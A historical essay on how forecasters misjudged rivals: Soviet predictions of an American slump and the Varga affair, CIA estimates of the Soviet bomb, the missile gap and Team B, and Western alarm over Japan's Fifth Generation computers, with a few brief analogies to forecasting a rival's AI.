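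The party's criticism sharpened in the summer of 1947, after Washington announced the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe. The first target was a book on Britain's war economy by Varga's colleague L. Eventov. The party journal *Bolshevik* condemned him for, among other things, suggesting that the Western allies had delayed their invasion of France because they had not produced enough equipment, rather than out of hostility to the Soviet Union. On 7 October *Pravda* announced that Varga's institute would merge with Ostrovityanov's. Ostrovityanov became director of the combined institute, which came under the state planning commission. Nikolai Voznesensky, the commission's head and a member of the Politburo, had asked for this arrangement. In a book published that winter, he called talk of the capitalist state's "decisive role" nonsense.

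In one of the last issues of Varga's journal, which closed at the end of 1947, his colleague Lev Mendelson predicted a short upswing in the West as consumers spent money they had been unable to spend during the war. Economists now consider this "deferred demand" a large part of the reason the expected slump did not occur. Critics later denounced the idea because it contradicted the Marxist law that workers under capitalism grow poorer.

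In 1948 the merged institute held five large sessions on capitalism and devoted four of them mostly to denouncing Varga and his school. It also replaced the entire staff of the section that collected statistics on capitalist economies. Most of Varga's colleagues recanted, and some attacked one another. In October Varga instead questioned another doctrine, Lenin's thesis that capitalist powers must go to war with one another. He argued that America was now so much stronger than the rest that such a war was very unlikely. Ostrovityanov reminded him what had happened in the party's history to people who persisted in their mistakes.

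The party made Varga recant in March 1949, which he did with the words "better late than never". He renounced most of his theory, including his claims about the state, capitalist planning, the colonies and the peaceful road to socialism. The CIA noticed that he said nothing about his forecast that a depression was years away, or about the inevitability of war.

### Why Varga fell

The CIA interpreted the affair as a dispute over foreign policy. Its analysts thought that people high in the leadership must have shared the unorthodox views of Varga and his colleagues, because the party had let them publish those views for so long. They cited Ruth Fischer, a former German communist who knew Varga and could not imagine such a conformist holding out without powerful protection. They also reported a rumour that Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, had expected an American depression to wreck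 the Marshall Plan, and that his Politburo colleague Anastas Mikoyan had thought American capitalism more stable. On this account, Varga lost because relations with the West collapsed and his views became inconvenient.

Evans mostly agrees. He points out that the attacks on Varga grew worse as the Cold War did, and that Varga probably had protectors, since he resisted for two dangerous years. But the two men Evans identifies as Varga's most powerful opponents were gone by the time *Pravda* printed his recantation. Zhdanov had died in August 1948, and Voznesensky's dismissal had been announced two days before the recantation appeared. If a hard-line faction had caused Varga's fall, its defeat should have made his position easier.

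The political scientist Jerry Hough blamed Varga's ideas about reform in Eastern Europe instead. The timing fits, since Moscow was tightening its control there in 1947. But according to Barghoorn's footnotes, Varga had moved towards the party line on Eastern Europe in an article of March 1947, before the discussion took place. Either the authorities did not accept the correction, or Eastern Europe was not their main concern.

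The historian William Taubman doubted that Stalin objected to Varga's economics, since Stalin seemed to share his undogmatic view of capitalism's near future. Documents from the Russian archives, which opened long after the CIA wrote its study, partly support this view and point to a third cause. Party officials had received complaints about the institute's staff since the early 1940s, and Zhdanov's followers distrusted the staff for their age, personal histories and ethnic origins. Varga, a Hungarian Jew, recanted during a campaign against "cosmopolitans" whose victims were mainly Jews. Voznesensky's former assistant later claimed that his chief had started the new attack on Varga, and the planning commission did gain an institute from it.

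These explanations are compatible. Officials who wanted control of Varga's institute, or disliked its staff, needed a charge to bring against them, and they found several in his book. The archival evidence weakens the idea that Stalin punished Varga for predicting capitalist stability, but doctrine still mattered, because Varga's enemies would have found it much harder to attack an orthodox book.

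Few economists now risked serious research. The merged institute published no scholarly work on capitalism in 1948 and only one in 1951. Its section on capitalist business conditions produced nothing that year because it could not find qualified people. Its managers kept demanding bold, original studies, but most of its economists stuck to quoting Marx. The CIA concluded that by then Stalin could hardly have obtained an accurate appraisal of Western economies even if he had wanted one.

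### The forecast and the American economy

Meanwhile the American economy grew. The table compares official American figures, as later revised, with the forecasts and claims of Soviet leaders and economists.

| Year | Change in American output, after inflation | Americans unemployed | Soviet forecast or claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | −11.6% | 2.3 million (3.9%) | Zhdanov: factories are closing, unemployment is growing |
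| 1947 | −1.1% | 2.3 million (3.9%) | Molotov, by rumour: a depression is imminent |
| 1948 | +4.1% | 2.3 million (3.8%) | |
| 1949 | −0.6% | 3.6 million (5.9%) | 18 million are unemployed |
| 1950 | +8.7% | 3.3 million (5.3%) | Rearmament can only delay the crisis |
| 1951 | +8.0% | 2.1 million (3.3%) | Arms production will ruin consumers |
| 1952 | +4.1% | 1.9 million (3.0%) | Stalin: output in the main capitalist countries will shrink |
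| 1953 | +4.7% | 1.8 million (2.9%) | 12 million are unemployed |
| 1954 | −0.6% | 3.5 million (5.5%) | Varga: a crash like that of the 1930s is approaching |
| 1955 | +7.1% | 2.9 million (4.4%) | A world crisis will "soon begin" |

US output was about 40% higher in 1955 than in 1946. Over those years, annual unemployment stayed below 6%, compared with about 25% in 1933. Output did fall sharply in 1946, which could have looked like the predicted slump from the output figures alone. But the fall came from the end of war production, and most of the people who left the forces and the arms factories found other work.

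Varga's forecast was much more accurate than the official one. America had a mild recession from late 1948 to late 1949, about when he had expected a routine crisis, and no depression followed within ten years. But the recession encouraged people who expected the larger slump. Soviet newspapers announced that a crisis had begun in America and would soon spread across the capitalist world. In November 1949, when the American economy was already recovering, Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest deputies, suggested that America was worse off than on the eve of the Great Depression. He did not say when the full depression would arrive.

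After his recantation, Varga himself published the Soviet claim of 18 million unemployed, which was about five times the American figure and higher than the number out of work in 1933. By 1953 the Soviet figure had dropped to 12 million. The CIA observed that even these doctored statistics showed a Western recovery. The economist A. Kats later reached 21 million by adding part-time workers and the American armed forces to people without jobs.

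Soviet economists said that Marshall Plan aid and high military production had postponed the expected slump. After the Korean War began in 1950, they made the same argument about rearmament. Nobody said how long the slump could be postponed. The most precise date the CIA found in forecasts of capitalism's collapse from these years was the second half of the twentieth century, which an economist gave in 1952.

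Stalin restated the doctrine that autumn in *Economic Problems of Socialism in the USSR*. He wrote that some comrades were mistaken in believing that wars between capitalist countries were no longer inevitable. He insisted that monopolies had subjugated the capitalist state, not merely merged with it. He also argued that the capitalist world market would shrink because the socialist countries had left it, and that production in America, Britain and France would shrink too. Varga praised the work and withdrew his claim about war.

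The CIA judged that after 1949 Stalin almost certainly did not think a slump was imminent. Its evidence was indirect. The leadership's anniversary speeches for 1950 and 1951 hardly mentioned an American depression, and by early 1952 Soviet officials were courting Western traders at an economic conference in Moscow. They would have had less reason to do so if they expected a Western slump. But Moscow also wanted to break the Western embargo on strategic goods, so it might have talked about trade anyway.

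### What changed after Stalin

Stalin died in March 1953, and Varga's next book came out in August. Most of it was orthodox. Varga even described southern and western France as "internal colonies" of the north, and some Soviet colleagues objected. But in the conclusions, which he probably wrote after Stalin's death, he argued that besides taking goods from consumers, American military spending raised total production by putting idle factories and workers to use. His critics saw that this undermined the rule that rearmament must impoverish workers, and complained that he had replaced the laws of capitalism with government spending, but this time nobody forced him to recant.

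According to the rearmament explanation, only arms orders had prevented a depression, so cutting them should have brought one on. After the Korean armistice of July 1953, American military spending fell from about 14% of national output to about 11% in 1955. A recession followed, and in January 1954 Varga announced in *Pravda* that the crisis had begun. In April he told American listeners in a radio broadcast that a calamity like that of the early 1930s was coming ever faster. The recession ended the next month, and output grew by 7% in 1955. Arms spending evidently mattered to the American economy, as Varga had said, but the cuts did not bring on a depression.

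In September 1955 the economist A. Bechin predicted that a world crisis on the scale of the 1930s would soon begin, quite possibly with an American downturn "in the next few months". The CIA took him seriously because two of his earlier articles had anticipated changes in Soviet economic policy by months. Its analysts suggested that Soviet leaders were stirring up discontent in the Middle East because they expected a depression to preoccupy Washington in an election year. They acknowledged that this was speculation, and one economist's article was weak evidence for it. The American economy kept growing in 1956.

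The party leadership publicly revised the doctrine at its Twentieth Congress in February 1956. Mikoyan complained that Soviet scholars studied modern capitalism badly, picking out facts that suggested a coming crisis instead of examining the whole picture. He said that Stalin's prediction of shrinking output in America, Britain and France was hardly correct, since production there had grown. The party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the congress that war was not inevitable and that workers might come to power through parliaments, which was much the same as what Varga had said before he lost his institute.

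Khrushchev also falsely claimed that Marxist-Leninists had always rejected the idea that the general crisis meant complete stagnation. The year before, the economist I. Trakhtenberg had criticised colleagues who wrote that capitalism was permanently in crisis and could no longer grow.

The Academy of Sciences founded the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in 1956 to resume the work of Varga's institute. Evans dates the revival to 1957, when the new institute's journal first appeared, and the CIA recorded a forerunner, the Institute of the Economy of Modern Capitalism, set up in August 1955. Stalin had Voznesensky shot in 1950, and Varga won a Lenin Prize in 1963.

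By now Soviet leaders had given up the date of the crisis and several related beliefs, but they kept the theory that capitalism was in terminal decline. How far the evidence should have changed their minds depends on what they had originally believed. Suppose that in 1945 an official was 90% sure that America's chance of a major slump was one in five each year, and gave the other 10% to a chance of one in fifty. Ten years without a slump had about an 11% chance on the first view and an 82% chance on the second, so his confidence in the first should have fallen to about 54%. The same ten years were barely evidence against Varga's forecast, because he had said that a major depression was at least ten years away and had not named a latest date. The theory of capitalism's general crisis never had a latest date either.

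In the new programme it adopted in October 1961, the party declared that capitalism had entered a third stage of its general crisis, which, unlike the first two, had not begun with a world war. The party also accepted that monopolies and the state had joined forces to prop the system up. It forecast that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per head by 1970 and build the foundations of a communist society by 1980.

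According to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Soviet output per head was about 35% of the American level in 1960. To meet the promise of drawing level in ten years, it would have had to grow about 11% a year faster than America's. Soviet statisticians put the starting point higher, which made the promise look more plausible in Moscow. On Maddison's figures, Soviet output per head reached only about 37% of the American level by 1970 and fell back to about 35% by 1980. The Soviet Union did overtake America in some of the goods its planners counted most carefully, including steel in the early 1970s.

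Khrushchev lost power in 1964, and his successors gradually stopped mentioning the deadlines. The party formally removed them only in 1986, in a new edition of the programme that still described the general crisis of capitalism as deepening.

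## American estimates of Soviet bombs and missiles, 1945–1976

The Soviet state kept its weapons secret, so American analysts could not learn about them from newspapers, as Varga's institute could about American employment. They filled the gaps with theories of what the Soviet system could build and what its leaders wanted.

### The expected atomic monopoly

General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 1945 he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy that another country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years to catch up, and more likely 20. He thought it might take five to seven years with plenty of American, British and Swiss engineering help. According to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, this was Groves's third estimate in three months. He had given the War Department figures of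 up to ten years in September, and the House of Representatives a range of five to 20 years in October.

Groves thought foreign scientists could master the basic science in about two years, but he doubted that the Soviet Union could do the engineering or find the uranium. He had helped set up an Anglo-American trust that controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, a secret most other forecasters did not know.

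He had also asked American companies about Soviet industry. Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence describes a call in May 1945 to G. W. Read of DuPont, the chemical company that built the American plutonium plant. Read said Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow were so unskilled that they had let machinery "pound itself to death". He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like DuPont's, even with the blueprints.

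Groves's forecast was partly ideological. He told the senators that atomic plants needed workers whose skill and faithfulness would be hard to match outside America. He also thought forced labour was useless for anything harder than shovelling, because one resentful worker could ruin a process by turning a valve. Gordin thinks Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down, including the uranium shortage and the state of their industry. But Groves did not account for Stalin's power to strip factories from Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of a hungry population.

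Many Manhattan Project scientists expected a much shorter monopoly than Groves did. According to Houghton, this was because they had studied and worked with Soviet physicists in Western Europe before the war. Three hundred scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, warned against using the American timetable as a guide, because Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work. But many of these scientists also wanted international control of atomic energy, which a short monopoly made more urgent, so their forecast, like Groves's, suited the policy they favored.

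| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | James Franck's committee of Chicago scientists | 1948–49 |
| November 1945 | Groves, if the Soviets worked in secrecy | 1960–65 |
| 1946 | The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | CIA's estimates office | 1950–53 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
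| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | The same |
| *29 August 1949* | | *First Soviet test* |

Gordin points out that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. They seldom specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, so "five years" could refer to different milestones.

### Why the CIA's date slipped

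The CIA's analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, and several had worked on the Manhattan Project. Steury (2005) explains in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that Soviet secrecy left the analysts with little direct evidence, so they relied on what they thought they could measure, above all the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and Western governments restricted exports of the equipment for processing it.

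Late in 1946, a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from its compounds. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of the calcium leaving for a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's account of the factory.

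The CIA calculated that this much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have used up its estimated uranium reserves within about four years. In June 1947 the analysts concluded that such a programme was impossible. They kept their estimate of the reserves and doubted the calcium figure, which came from a spy. But the Soviets were already mining uranium in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

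The same report calculated when the Soviets could have a bomb if they matched the American pace. It assumed that they had just reached the stage of a small experimental reactor, which the Americans reached in December 1942, 31 months before their first test. Counting 31 months from June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit. The first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946, and the first Soviet test came 32 months later. That was only a month longer than the American interval, although Steury thinks American experience gave no valid timetable for the Soviet programme. The analysts' starting date was nearly six months late. They then treated the American pace as the worst case, and by 1948 they expected the Soviets to take over three years longer.

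In July 1948 the CIA told President Harry Truman that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had supposed, but it still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. In the same memorandum, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. Stalin's impatience was as much a sign of pressure as of failure, but the report fitted the expectation of delay.

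The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* assessed the Soviet program as of 1 July 1949. A text at the National Security Archive mentions signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. The committee cautioned that it might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any material to process. It cited the plant to justify mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb and kept 1953 as the most probable date.

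### The air samples

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filter papers to catch radioactive dust. One filter was slightly more radioactive than the level that set off an official alert. According to Burr (2009), this was the 112th alert since the Air Force set up its detection system, and all the others had natural causes. Nobody had much reason to be alarmed until a second filter from the same plane gave a higher reading. The Air Force then sent up every available plane to collect more samples.

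Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces a mixture of radioactive substances that decay at different known speeds. A chemist can calculate when the atoms split by measuring how much of each substance remains. A bomb produces these substances all at once, whereas a reactor produces them over weeks or months, so a leak from a reactor should contain material of mixed ages. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes hundreds of samples from across the northern hemisphere that agreed in composition and age. A company under contract to the Air Force and the laboratory at Los Alamos analysed the dust separately, British planes collected more of it, and the US Navy found traces in rainwater. None of these tests required knowing how much uranium the Soviets had or how good their mechanics were.

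William Webster, the Defense Department's atomic energy deputy, expected some people to find the result hard to accept, so he proposed a panel of eminent scientists under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research and whom both the military and the Commission trusted. On 19 September the panel found the samples consistent with the explosion of an atomic bomb on 29 August. The next day the CIA's estimates office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

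Louis Johnson, the defense secretary, did not accept the finding at first. Webster told him that 95% of the experts did, and Johnson preferred to side with the other 5%. He had built his reputation on cutting the defense budget, and a Soviet bomb would make that much harder. Groves thought that the readings might be mistaken or might come from an accident. According to notes by Truman's aide George Elsey, filed with the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949), Truman delayed the announcement because he wanted to be sure, and because Britain was about to devalue the pound and he did not want two shocks at once. His statement of 23 September, as published by the Truman Library, refers to "an atomic explosion", and Hewlett and Duncan suggest that he chose the word "explosion" because he still doubted that it was a weapon.

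Those doubts continued after two more Soviet tests. In January 1953, days after leaving office, Truman told a reporter, "I am not convinced they have the bomb." Time's *Of A-Bombs & Squirrel Heads* pointed out that this contradicted his own announcements. Stars and Stripes' *Eisenhower Silent on Whether Soviet Has Workable Bomb* (1953) reported that President Eisenhower left it to the Atomic Energy Commission to answer. Truman no longer denied that something had exploded, but he doubted that the Soviets could put together the complicated mechanism of a bomb. Houghton traces this disbelief, which the filter-paper samples did not test, to contempt for "those Asiatics".

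After the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA defended its record by citing the more flattering of its two forecast dates. Its *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), issued that October, compared the test with the earlier date, mid-1950. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that he had been wrong by only a few months. Senator Brien McMahon then read out the date the CIA had considered most probable, which was nearly four years off.

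Others correctly blamed spies for the surprise. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit disagreed, insisting in a letter to *The New York Times* in December 1949 that the Russians had built their bomb without any American help. He compared his countrymen's disbelief with the overconfidence of German officials during the war. Seven weeks later, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the Los Alamos designs to Moscow. Spying had saved the Soviets a year or two. This partly supported the belief that they were technically backward, but American policy had depended on the forecast that the monopoly would last, and that forecast was still wrong.

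Some of the corrected estimates were too high. By October 1949, Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States, but even two years later they had only a handful of usable weapons. The Soviet test also set off a debate over the hydrogen bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to continue.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on the same kind of rocket. American analysts had underrated Soviet engineers before and were now less likely to do so. In December a special National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement in which any agency could record its dissent, forecast up to ten Soviet ICBMs ready for use by mid-1959 at the latest,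 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 within another year or two. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 by 1961, against 70 American ones. Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, campaigned against Eisenhower over this "missile gap".

Without a count of these missiles, the estimators calculated how many the Soviet Union could build if its leaders gave them priority, and assumed that they would. In January 1960 the new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates would now be based on what the Soviets probably would build instead of what they could. His critics accused him of manipulating the figures to hide the missile gap.

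The Air Force thought the Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and would build missiles as fast as possible. The Army and Navy thought they would settle for fewer. Each service's estimate also suited its budget. The Air Force was asking Congress for its own ICBMs and a new bomber, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for them. The Army and Navy were competing for the same money. Gordin noticed a similar split in the 1940s, when the Air Force expected an early Soviet bomb and the Navy a late one. Knowing each service's interest did not help anyone choose between the estimates, because officers can sincerely believe a figure that benefits them, and the figure may be right.

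By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on one forecast, and the estimate printed several.

| Estimate | CIA or joint figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960, forecast for mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961, launchers in place | 50–100 | About 120 | A few |
| September 1961, launchers in place | 10–25 | About 50 | |

In September 1961, the Soviet Union had four operational ICBM launch pads at Plesetsk, in the north, and two more at its test range. The United States had several dozen ICBMs, in addition to the missiles on its submarines.

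### What the photographs settled

The CIA's high-altitude U-2 planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since July 1956. They found the missile test range at Tyuratam but no ICBMs deployed elsewhere. The early Soviet missile had to travel by rail because of its size, so pilots followed railway lines looking for bases. But the planes made only 24 flights over the country and photographed roughly 15% of it.

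Suppose the Soviets had 100 missiles, four to a site, and had scattered the 25 sites at random. The chance of photographing 15% of the country and missing every site was 0.85 to the 25th power, or less than 2%, so finding nothing would have been strong evidence against a large force. But if the Soviets had put their missiles only where the planes had not flown, the chance of finding nothing was 100%. Someone who assumed this could keep forecasting a large force however many photographs showed no missiles. Someone can keep a forecast about a rival's AI in the same way, by assuming that the rival copied its models.

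In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, and Eisenhower stopped the flights. Powers had been due to photograph Plesetsk later in the flight. Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but the flights had been secret, so he could not show the public why.

Corona was a satellite that photographed the ground and dropped the film in a capsule, which a plane caught by its parachute over the Pacific. After a long run of failures, it returned its first pictures in August 1960. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights, though the pictures were much less sharp and clouds hid much of the ground. Over the next year Corona photographed most of the areas where analysts suspected ICBM bases, and many of the suspected sites turned out to be something else. The estimate of 21 September 1961 cut the joint figure to between 10 and 25 launchers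 and forecast no marked increase in the following months. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, was also reporting that the missile force was small.

The pictures could settle the argument because the agencies already agreed on how to recognise a base. U-2 photographs of Tyuratam had shown a launch pad, and the agencies all expected other bases to have similar rail lines and large concrete structures. They disagreed about the number of bases, which better coverage could establish. Analysts could accept the count without giving up their theories of Soviet intentions. Independent tests of a rival's AI models might settle some disputes in the same way.

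The Air Force still dissented in September 1961, with a figure about twelve times the number of pads at Plesetsk. Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon* describes Air Force photo interpreters who had earlier suspected that missiles were hidden in barns, a monastery tower and a Crimean War memorial. The joint estimate was also too high, by a factor of at least two. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, kept the programmes that the old figures had justified, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

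Analysts also could not tell from the photographs how many missiles the Soviets would build next. In 1965 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said he saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the American force. By 1972 they had about 1,500 ICBMs against America's 1,054. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts had been too low year after year. Analysts had counted the silos accurately once construction began, but had assumed that Soviet leaders would stop building at about the point where Americans thought more missiles were pointless.

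### Team B

Critics of the CIA took Wohlstetter's findings as a sign that the agency misunderstood Soviet aims. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed that a rival team re-estimate Soviet strength from the CIA's secret files. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in May 1976. The CIA's analysts became "Team A". Three outside panels studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives, but "Team B" usually means only the panel on objectives.

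Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the panel. The other members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and a young official named Paul Wolfowitz. The panel stated openly in its report that the organisers had picked people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Such a panel would probably have reported a grave threat whether or not there was one, so its conclusion was weak evidence. Its arguments, and any facts it found that the CIA had missed, could still be worth more than its conclusion.

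Team B had no new photographs or agents. It argued that the CIA concentrated on hardware because satellites could count it, and assumed that Soviet leaders wanted what Americans would want in their place. Pipes and his colleagues inferred Soviet motives from Russian history, communist doctrine and Soviet military writing. They concluded that Moscow rejected a balance in which neither side could win a nuclear war, wanted forces that could fight and win one, and might reach superiority within about ten years. Team B also based its forecast on doctrine, but it thought the CIA's forecasts were worse because they rested on an unstated one.

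Team B's treatment of missing evidence was harder to defend. The Soviets had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines other than by sound, but American intelligence had seen no such system in service. Team B found this hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that nobody had noticed.

Under Bayes' rule, the lack of sightings cannot make deployment more likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that such a system exists, and a 40% chance that American intelligence would have seen it by now if it did. Seeing nothing is then 60% likely if the system exists and certain if it does not, so the analyst should lower the probability that it exists from 50% to about 38%. If the system were impossible to detect, the probability would stay at 50%. Team B could reasonably say that the system might still exist, but not that the lack of sightings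 was a sign of it.

In the 1970s, though, the Soviet Union was building a huge secret biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty it had signed, and Western governments learned its scale only when scientists defected around 1990. Team B did not predict that programme, but analysts who believed only in weapons that satellites had photographed would have missed it too.

### Judging Team B

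The panel's weapons forecasts were mostly too high. It expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the Soviets had about 235. The separate panel on missile accuracy had argued that the CIA underrated Soviet guidance, but in 1985 the CIA concluded that one of the main Soviet ICBMs was about a third less accurate than it had assumed. The CIA had also found in 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since about 1976, the year Team B warned of a drive for superiority.

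The Senate intelligence committee reported in 1978 that Team B had represented only part of the range of informed opinion, which limited the exercise's value, but that some of the panel's criticisms of the CIA were sound. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had examined who was on the panel instead of whether it was right. Raymond Garthoff, who had once written estimates for the CIA, later compared the panel's criticisms with what historians learned after the Cold War. He judged nearly all of them wrong, always by overstating the danger. He was not a neutral judge, but an internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's own estimates since 1974 had regularly overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their forces. If so, Team B was pushing the agency toward larger errors.

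Pipes replied in *Commentary* in 1986 that the panel was one-sided on purpose, since Team A already supplied the other view, and that its job had been to explain Soviet aims rather than to count bombers. That is a fair answer to the complaint about membership, but it meant that somebody neutral had to judge between the two teams, and nobody did. When the teams met in November 1976, the young CIA analysts came off badly against a former deputy defense secretary. The official estimate that December was gloomier than the one before. Pipes credited his panel, but CIA officials denied that it had influenced them. Neither team had said what evidence would change its mind, as photographs had led the agencies to change their count in 1961. Choosing people with opposite opinions also did not test whether either team's way of reasoning was better. Later experiments with structured analysis and training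 have tried to test ways of reasoning.

Interviews with retired Soviet officers and officials, published in 1995 by the Pentagon contractor BDM, are the closest thing to a measurement of Soviet aims. BDM's researchers concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far nuclear weapons deterred the leadership. The interviews partly supported Team B, since Soviet generals had planned to fight a nuclear war and to strike first if they could. But the politicians who would have had to give the order were frightened of such a war. One retired general described a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev's hand shook, and he kept asking his defence minister whether it was really only an exercise.

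## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the Western alarm, 1981–1992

In response to Sputnik, which also helped set off the missile gap scare, the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The agency soon began funding artificial intelligence research and became the field's main source of money in the United States. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell attracted the agency by predicting that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Neither had happened by the early 1970s, and ARPA cut some researchers' contracts from $2 million a year to almost nothing. American AI researchers were still trying to win back their funding when Japan announced its own AI programme.

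### What Japan planned to build

In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, the Japanese government presented a ten-year plan for "Fifth Generation" computers. Engineers distinguished earlier generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors, but the planners defined the fifth by its abilities. Its machines would converse with people, understand speech and pictures, translate between languages, learn, and make decisions. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which many people credited with Japan's rise in steel, cars and electronics, would run the programme. The government promised about $450 million and expected companies to match it.

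The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo on 14 April 1982. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 researchers from eight electronics firms and two national laboratories for three years at a time. He insisted that they all be under 35.

ICOT's summary, *Aim of the Project*, describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the central function of future computers. In logic programming, the programmer supplies facts and rules instead of the usual step-by-step instructions, and the computer works out the steps. Given that Aiko is Ken's parent, that Ken is Yui's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can answer "Who is Yui's grandparent?" by searching for a proof. Each use of a rule counts as one logical inference.

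Computers of the time searched one step at a time on processors designed mostly for arithmetic. ICOT wanted to design processors for inference and connect many of them so they could search different branches at once. It aimed for 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 on existing machines.

The Fifth Generation design suited *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. One medical system at the University of Pittsburgh covered about 500 diseases and 3,500 signs and symptoms. A faster machine could search more rules, but people would still have to write them, and speed would not supply the everyday knowledge that specialists never think to write down.

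### The forecast of Japanese dominance

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had led the development of expert systems, advised the Japanese planners. In a keynote speech at the Tokyo conference, he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. According to Garvey, he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project. He and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* in 1983.

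Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) forecast in *The fifth generation*, a magazine article taken from their book, that Japan would gain an "unequivocal advantage" over the rest of the world, perhaps by the mid-1990s. They argued that knowledge was replacing land, labour and capital as the source of wealth, and that whoever sold it would dominate trade in everything else. In the book they warned that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They also thought that Japan would take a commanding lead even if its Fifth Generation project only partly succeeded.

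This forecast depended on a theory about states. Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought Japan would win because its government had recognised what was coming, drawn up a national plan and brought together universities, laboratories and competing firms to carry it out. In their view, America had invented the technology but was relying "on matters to take care of themselves". They quoted the sociologist Ezra Vogel, who attributed Japan's success to a "group-directed quest for knowledge".

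Some evidence supported the theory. American companies had once controlled the market for 16-kilobit memory chips, and by 1983 Japanese companies dominated the market for 64-kilobit chips. But with memory chips, Japanese firms had improved a product that already existed, whereas nobody had yet built a computer that could reason and converse as MITI described.

This forecast treated the rival's system as the stronger one, unlike the Soviet forecasts of American slumps or General Groves's forecast of a long atomic monopoly. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also argued against the doctrine that the Japanese could only copy. According to Lehmann-Haupt's (1983) review of their book in *The New York Times*, they answered that every great industrial nation goes through a phase of imitation. They were right to reject the stereotype, but the ability of Japanese engineers to invent did not prove that the Fifth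 Generation computers would work.

Feigenbaum also stood to gain from the forecast, because he had co-founded a company that sold expert systems and a large American programme would fund his field. He resembled the Air Force officers who had wanted money for missiles, except that the forecast could benefit him without coming true, as long as it persuaded Congress. On American television in late 1983 he said that the United States was clearly ahead in computers but would have to move fast to stay there.

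### Reading a plan as an achievement

Feigenbaum and McCorduck drew much of their evidence for Japan's future lead from the Japanese announcement. They alternated the sociologist Daniel Bell's description of a postindustrial society with sentences from the planners, and concluded from the similarity that Japan was already building such a society. When the planners said they were certain that the new computers would bring developments "heretofore undreamed of", Feigenbaum and McCorduck called this optimism justified.

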